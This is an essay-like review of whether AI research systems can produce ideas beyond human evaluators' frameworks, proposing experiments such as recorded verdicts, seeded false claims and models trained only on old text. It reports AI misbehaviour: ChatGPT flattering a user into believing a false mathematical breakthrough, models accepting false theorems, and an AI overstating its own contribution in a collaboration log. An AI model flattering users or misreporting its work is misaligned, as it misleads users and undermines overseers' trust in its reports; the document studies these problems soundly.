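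Experts in both studies read AI proposals. Those asked to rate novelty found them more novel than human proposals, while those whom Gupta and Pruthi asked to look for a source often found one. Gupta and Pruthi's experts had no human proposals to search, so the study can't establish that AI copies more than people do. The same search might also find sources for graduate students' proposals.

Software is so far a poor substitute for searching earlier work by hand. Every document that the experts called a direct copy had already passed an automatic check. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) reports a manual check of 45 AI-generated ideas that later research realised. Annotators compared each idea with 20 abstracts and judged 28 to be new and 17 already done. Of ten automatic checks, two rejected all 17 old ideas but also at least 24 of the 28 new ones, and two others rejected nothing.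 Some of the ideas were in the sample because a check had flagged them, so these rates would differ on a random batch, but none of the ten checks could reliably separate old ideas from new ones.

*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that the fault lies in how language models produce text, which lets a researcher unintentionally take credit for someone else's idea. This is a serious problem for assigning credit, but it matters less to the sceptic's claim, because an idea copied from a paper the evaluator has never read can still go beyond her concepts.

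### People convinced that they had made a breakthrough

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about π. Three weeks and some 300 hours of conversation later, he believed that they had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet, and he was trying to warn the authorities. The New York Times analysed the transcript that August and reported that Brooks had asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that ChatGPT had reassured him. He stopped believing in the theory after he described it to Google's Gemini, which told him that it was almost certainly false.

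Brooks did look for confirmation, as a careful evaluator should, but he kept asking the system that had proposed the idea. Using a different system wasn't enough by itself. When the reporters had other chatbots, including Gemini, continue the conversation from partway through, those chatbots gave much the same encouragement as ChatGPT. The help seems to have come from a judge that started fresh, without hundreds of pages of agreement to continue.

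Flattery is a likely cause. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer an answer that agrees with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT within days of releasing it because the model was praising users for almost anything. The company said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. The problem extends to mathematics. BrokenMath, a 2025 test, asks models to prove theorems that have been altered to make them false. GPT-5, the best model tested, went along with the false statement 29 per cent of the time.

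Individual press stories like Brooks's don't show how common the experience is. We also can't tell whether a blunter chatbot would have changed what happened to him, and some people reached grand false theories long before there were chatbots to agree with them. But a person with no training can now use a chatbot to produce pages of professional-looking argument for such a theory, so polish is no longer a useful way for readers to decide what deserves attention.

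### Helping evaluators judge better

Showing evaluators the AI system's reasons is the simplest way to help them, but it doesn't work dependably. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, note that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. They add that human approval is meaningful only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for more checks and overrule the system, and that it may otherwise become a formality.

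In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a less informed judge hears both sides before picking one. In a 2024 experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked human judges questions about stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. The judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent when they saw only the question and the possible answers. Debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so each debate gave them a little reliable evidence. The gain might be much smaller on questions where neither side could offer evidence the judge could verify.

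A 2025 experiment by Salman Rahman and colleagues bears more directly on prior frameworks, because the judges already had opinions on the topics. They assessed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and were more accurate after talking to two AI advisers on opposite sides than after talking to a single one. On COVID-19, debate improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points for people who started with mainstream beliefs. Sceptics still improved, but only by about 5 points.

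Written criticism can help people find errors. OpenAI reported in 2024 that people reviewing computer code using a model trained to write critiques did better than unaided reviewers about 60 per cent of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, so its users had to check its criticisms as well as the code. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a trial of the same idea for whole research papers. The organisers planted 36 errors in a paper written by AI and gave half of the reviewers an AI assistant that could answer questions about the record of the work. Planting errors is a good design because the organisers know what there is to find, but with only eight reviewers, the effect would have to be very large to be convincing.

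Breaking a judgement into parts may be the most promising way to help people judge unfamiliar ideas, though few experiments isolate its effect. A formal proof, which Lean checks step by step, is the extreme case. Gupta and Pruthi did something like this for novelty by asking whether a method matched a particular paper's step by step, which that paper's author can confirm more readily than a general impression that an idea is new. Some questions are harder to divide. Chen and colleagues found that AI judges agreed with people most on whether a proposal was clear and detailed, and less on whether it was novel or feasible, which matters most for an unfamiliar idea.

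*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* describes a tool that 22 researchers rated as good support for their creativity. Those ratings are not evidence that the researchers judged novelty better when using the tool.

None of these aids gives an evaluator a concept that she lacks. Khan's judges could follow the stories and Rahman's sceptics understood the claims about COVID-19, so the experiments are about results that people did not foresee or at first rejected. For such results, the experiments count against the strong form of the sceptic's claim, because people changed their verdicts after seeing evidence or being asked a narrower question. For a concept-extending result, the opposing debater would have to explain the new concept before attacking it, and the judge would have to learn it from two systems that disagree about whether it makes sense.

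## Experiments that could show a framework has been exceeded

In June 2026, hardly any algebraists had written down how confident they were in the Jacobian conjecture, so it is hard to say how many would have denied that it was false. Researchers who want to know whether a discovery loop took people beyond their prior framework have to collect such records deliberately. They also have to distinguish learning from persuasion, and new concepts from new uses of old ones. Five experimental designs would each help with part of this, and a log of who had which idea first can add evidence.

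### Verdicts recorded in advance

Before the evaluators see any of the loop's results, someone outside the panel reduces each one to a bare statement and mixes in statements that failed their tests. The evaluators mark each statement as true, false, undecided or impossible to understand, and say what test would change their minds. They see the evidence only after answering.

If evaluators mark a claim as false and then accept it after it passes the test they named, the process has produced a result that they first rejected and now have good reason to accept. A statement they marked as impossible to understand may extend their concepts, but it may also be nonsense.

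The main confound is that asking people for a verdict affects their later judgment. Someone who has written that a claim is false may defend that verdict for longer than she otherwise would, while someone who has thought about the claim for a month may come to accept it without seeing any evidence. The experimenters could measure these effects with one panel that gives verdicts only at the end and another that gives them twice without seeing any evidence.

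The AlphaZero study was a small trial of this design, since the grandmasters chose their moves before they saw the program's. Published papers occasionally record expert judgement in a similar way. In 1990 the physicists Harada and Mikeska compared two chains of tiny magnets, called spins. In one chain, each spin interacts with its nearest and next-nearest neighbours, and in the other only with its nearest neighbours and an outside field. They showed that the chains have matching statistics, but argued that nobody could derive this by pairing up individual arrangements of spins, because the result of rotations in three dimensions depends on their order.

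*A Human-AI Theorem Connecting Spontaneous and Field-Induced Mechanisms of Collective Behavior* contains such a derivation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol built it from reflections, and it works whatever effect the order of rotations has. The proof is about a page long, and any physicist can check it. It is less clear how many physicists still accepted the 1990 argument by 2026, because no one surveyed them.

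### Logs of who had a route first

Weiguo Yin, who wrote that paper, also tried to document who had thought of what. Yin published a timestamped, 154-page transcript of the collaboration and distinguished knowing about a problem from having some idea of how to solve it. At the start, Yin knew that the arrangement-by-arrangement question was open for two kinds of spin but had no route to an answer, and deliberately did not mention the question to the AI system.

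The system came across the question in the literature anyway. It also proposed a generalisation that Yin had not considered, in which the forces between spins can follow any formula. Yin then asked about spins in any number of dimensions, and the system replied with the proof. Yin later noticed that the same proof works when the forces vary along the chain.

Withholding problems makes the nine-step scale partly checkable. If a system solves a problem that nobody gave it, the person probably did not hand over the solution. But the transcript records only what Yin typed, not everything Yin had in mind, and Yin designed the scale, applied it and wrote the paper. Requests can also contain hints. In one, Yin wrote that there was "a remarkably clean microscopic geometric derivation" for lower dimensions and that it seemed to hold in all of them. Yin fairly credits the system with the result that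 suggested this, but by then their contributions were hard to separate.

Yin suggests replaying the conversation with fresh copies of the system that lack the later discoveries, and varying when the human steps in. If the copies found the proof without Yin's hint, the case for crediting the system would be much stronger. Researchers could also give a third party a sealed list of their ideas before they start. But even with a perfect log, they could tell only who first had a route to the proof, not whether the proof needed concepts that the person lacked.

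Without a log, the evidence is mostly people's memories, which hindsight distorts. AI systems' accounts of their own contributions are also unreliable. In Yin's transcript, the system rated one of its contributions at step 8 of the scale, but it belonged at step 4 by Yin's definitions.

The Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger used ChatGPT on a problem about gluons, the particles that carry the force binding atomic nuclei. He told Harvard Gazette (2026) that at one moment it felt like working with "a creative person", but added, "that's all psychological". His caution is sensible, because a scientist could have the same feeling about a system that had found an obscure paper, and could lack it about one that had gradually changed her mind.

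### False claims argued equally well

An evaluator who accepts a true claim has not learned much if she would have accepted a false one presented in the same way. To test whether she would, experimenters can mix false claims with the true ones and have the same system argue for each with equal fluency and at equal length. The evaluators know that some claims are false but not which ones. The experimenters need a source of truth that neither the evaluators nor the system can see, such as unpublished measurements.

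If evaluators accept true claims far more often than false ones, something other than eloquence is persuading them. The main confound is that the arguments for true and false claims may not be equally well written. A system may write less convincingly for claims that contradict its training data, and the evaluators would then be responding to the writing. One check is to ask other people to rate the arguments for persuasiveness alone.

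The debate experiments partly tested this design, because one debater in each pair argued for a wrong answer. The planted errors in the *DiscoveryAgent* trial served a similar purpose.

### An example with sixty claims

Recording verdicts in advance and seeding the loop with false claims work well together. Suppose a panel judges 60 claims, of which 20 are true. Before the loop, it endorses four true claims and two false ones. Afterwards it endorses 14 true claims and six false ones, including all those it endorsed before.

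| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed before the loop | 4 | 2 |
| Newly endorsed after the loop | 10 | 4 |
| Never endorsed | 6 | 34 |
| Total | 20 | 40 |

The panel now endorses 14 of the 20 truths instead of four. The share of endorsed claims that are true hardly changes, from 4 of 6 (67 per cent) to 14 of 20 (70 per cent), so looking only at that share would miss most of the loop's effect.

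The new endorsements are also much more accurate than chance. Of the 54 claims that the panel did not endorse at first, 16 (30 per cent) are true, so 14 picked at random would include about four true ones. The panel's 14 new endorsements include ten (71 per cent). Random picking would do this well only about once in 5,000 tries, if the claims are unrelated to each other.

The 71 per cent depends on the proportion of claims that were true, so it would not apply to a loop that produces mostly false ones. Comparing the panel's acceptance rates for true and false claims gives a more portable measure. The panel came to accept 10 of the 16 true claims it had passed over (63 per cent) and 4 of the 38 false ones (11 per cent), so it was about six times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one. If only one candidate in a hundred were true, only about 6 per cent of the claims newly accepted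 by a panel with the same rates would be true.

The ten truths are evidence against the sceptic, because the panel was first shown each one as a bare claim, declined to endorse it, and later accepted it. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the panel first marked the claims as false or was undecided. If it was undecided about all ten, it learned ten things without giving up a belief. Only claims it had marked as false are initially rejected results in the strongest sense. The panel also endorsed two false claims at the start, and the loop corrected neither. Two cases are too few to prove much, but they are a reason to check whether the loop ever tests what its evaluators already believe.

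The example does not yet show what changed the panel's mind. To find out, the experimenters need a randomly assigned, persuasion-only control group that reads the same arguments for the same length of time but sees no test results. Suppose this group newly endorses 14 claims, four true and ten false. That is 25 per cent of the available truths and 26 per cent of the falsehoods, so the arguments alone did not help the group tell true claims from false ones, and the first panel's success came from the tests.

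If the control group also picked ten truths and four falsehoods, the tests would have added nothing. The arguments for the true claims may have been better, or people may have been able to sort the claims by thinking harder with the concepts they already had, which would support the sceptic's view. A further group that judged the claims twice, without arguments or tests, would help distinguish these explanations.

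Even with a perfect control group, the experiment would not show that the panel had gained a new concept. Its members understood all 60 claims well enough to judge them at the start, so they could already state every one. The arguments might still have introduced a new concept, just as a method for solving equations introduced √−1 even though the solutions were real numbers. To find out, researchers would have to test whether people can use the idea on other problems and whether they could have reached their final verdicts without it.

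### Teaching the concept

To test whether people can use a concept, experimenters randomly divide learners into two groups. One studies examples of the concept, and the other studies equally polished examples of something else, such as a concept known to be wrong. Both groups then work on new problems, and the scoring must be independent of the teacher. Chess players could continue games from the moves they chose against an unrelated program, and mathematicians could submit proofs to the proof checker Lean.

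If the first group does better, its members have learned something specific that works. The second group controls for the main confound, which is that any lesson from a strong system may make people try harder or look for stranger answers. Selection is another problem, because the AlphaZero team taught only the concepts that passed its filters for teachability and novelty, fewer than 2 in 100. Even a clear success would therefore show little about the rest.

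That study also lacked a second group and an independent score. The game about accepting early losses had both, but its idea was too simple to count as a new concept.

A decisive chess experiment would have to be much larger. The four grandmasters solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before their lessons and 47 per cent afterwards. If players who studied a decoy reached 37 per cent, the experimenters would need about 380 answers from each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the 10-point difference from 47 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Each group would need 32 players solving 12 puzzles each, and more if some players are much stronger than others.

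### Doing without the concept

Formal mathematics is the easiest place to study whether people could have managed without a concept, because anyone can replace a defined term with its definition. The old concepts are therefore always enough in principle, and the useful question is how much longer the proof becomes without the new ones. For example, if the first of ten definitions uses an original term twice, and each later definition uses the previous one twice, writing out the last in full produces 1,024 copies of the original term. With thirty definitions, it produces more than a billion.

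Cao and Yang's two-part test can be run as an experiment. A 200-line definition that shortens each of ten proofs by 50 lines passes the first part, because it removes 500 lines and adds only 200. If it shortened only three proofs, it would remove 150 lines and fail. For the second part, researchers could run the same theorem-proving system twice on problems chosen in advance, with the same amount of compute, and include the concept in its library for only one run. If the system solves more problems with the concept, the concept extends what a system with limited compute can prove.

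The main confound is the skill of whoever writes the version without the concept, because usually nobody can prove that a much shorter version doesn't exist. The code for the Riemann proof, for example, shrank more than two-hundredfold in five days, so measuring it on the first day would have greatly overestimated the necessary length.

Scientific theories outside mathematics have no line counts, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Geometric Signatures of Conceptual Reorganization* (2026) places papers on a map where similar texts lie close together, removes the papers about one concept, and measures how far the rest of the map shifts. In a collection of 2,314 documents on special relativity and related physics, removing those about special relativity shifted the map six times as far as removing those about any other concept.

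The method looks promising, but strict sorting left only 62 documents for ten concepts, and four of the concepts had none. The researchers also chose a case whose answer is already well known. A large shift is evidence that a field reorganised around an idea, not that people could not have expressed the idea in the old terms.

*Nothing from Something* (2026) removes a concept before training. Small models built like the 2019 system GPT-2 learned arithmetic without zero and were then tested on problems that require it. They had difficulty even with this simple case, though models first trained on ordinary language did better. This mildly supports the suspicion that a model trained without any hint of a concept will struggle to invent it, but GPT-2 is so much weaker than today's systems that generalising would be rash.

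### Models trained only on old text

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) repeats a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. To test this, experimenters would train a model from scratch on text from before the cutoff, give it the problems and measurements of the time, and see what it proposes.

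A success would show that a system can generate a theory missing from everything it has read. We would learn less about evaluators, because the people marking its answer already know relativity. Historians could help, since physicists' reactions in 1915 are on record.

The training cutoff needs to be chosen carefully. Einstein had the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. The training data of a model with a 1911 cutoff might include both papers, in which case the model would be finishing work Einstein had already begun. The data might also include neither, because Einstein published in German and most of the large models so far are trained on English text.

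Some people expect the experiment to fail. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that Einstein had almost no errors to correct. Newton's theory fitted nearly every observation, and astronomers had blamed the one known exception, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, on an unseen planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would also have explained the drift with an unseen planet.

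The argument seems right about systems that look only at data. But a system that also checked its theories for consistency would have found a serious conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly over any distance, and special relativity, which physicists had by 1905 and which allows nothing to travel faster than light. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) includes consistency requirements along with the observations in its version of the test.

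Deryugina doubts that a model trained on everything known in 1875 would have reached relativity, because its sources all assumed absolute time and an ether that carried light. Several of Deryugina's other examples, such as the electron and the structure of DNA, depended on measurements nobody had yet made. A fair test would therefore let the model request experiments and give it the results that people of the period could have obtained.

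Language models with early training cutoffs now exist. Levine and colleagues trained *talkie*, a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 260 billion word fragments of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which is about half the size of *talkie*. *GPT-1905* is smaller still, and its training text covers Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity. The Machina Mirabilis project has already tried to reconstruct relativity.

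These models are too weak for a failure to mean much. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, where guessing would score about 25 per cent. TypewriterLM scored 43 per cent and *talkie* scored 56, while a modern model with fewer parameters than either scored 77. Unfamiliar modern wording explains some of the gap, but only 0.13 per cent of TypewriterLM's training text came from the collection of Royal Society papers, and its other sources are mostly library books. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion word fragments of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

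A success would raise the opposite worry, that the answer had leaked into the training text. Leaks can come from modern introductions to old books, wrong dates in catalogues, and transcription software that sometimes inserts modern facts. An earlier version of *talkie* described Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal laws, although its training text was supposed to stop in 1930.

Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both to periodicals that their filter had dated by the year the series began. This is especially worrying for the Einstein test, because the same error could let in a 1920 article on relativity from a physics journal that began in 1890.

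TypewriterLM was tested for leakage with questions about 1,168 events from after its cutoff. One version could say something correct and specific about 0.6 per cent of them. This figure may understate the leakage, because the same version managed only 20.3 per cent for earlier events, which it was supposed to know. If leaked facts are as hard to recall as legitimate ones, then about 3 per cent of later events left some trace in the model. A test built on famous events could also miss a single stray physics article.

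Researchers also check whether descriptions of events after a model's cutoff are harder for it to predict. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of Classical Chinese, reports that models of older text without the same cutoff show a similar rise in difficulty, so the rise does not prove that the training text is free of later material. Training several models with different cutoffs might be a better check. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces Polish models of this kind, lists several such families, including one with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. A model whose text ends decades too early should fail the Einstein test, and if it passes as easily as the others, the experimenters should suspect that later text leaked into its training data.

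Training a model for each discovery is expensive, and the obvious shortcuts are unreliable. One is to tell a modern model to ignore later knowledge, but *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a finding that models recall past economic figures even when told to respect a historical boundary. Another is to disguise the discovery, as Mishra, Sahu and colleagues do in *AInstein* by rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical vocabulary. But whoever writes the puzzle knows the answer and may give it away through the choice of clues.

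In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a model had to say which of two theories reinterpreted the existing evidence, in three historical episodes and two invented ones. It was right 87 per cent of the time when the theories had their usual names and 48 per cent when neutral labels disguised them, which is no better than guessing. It was always right about relativity, even in disguise, because the formula revealed which theory it was. On the other disguised episodes it scored 17 out of 48. The names may also have helped in ways unrelated to memory, since the model also did well on the invented episodes when the theories were named.

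Invented worlds avoid the problem of memory. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* proposes giving systems artificial worlds with hidden laws and seeing whether they can find simple theories of those worlds. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reports preregistered tests of leading models in invented physical worlds. The designer of such a world already has the concepts behind its laws, so a system's findings can't go beyond the designer's framework, but they may go beyond the framework of a panel that has never seen the laws. The designer would know which claims about the world were true, and could give the panel sixty claims to judge before the loop began.
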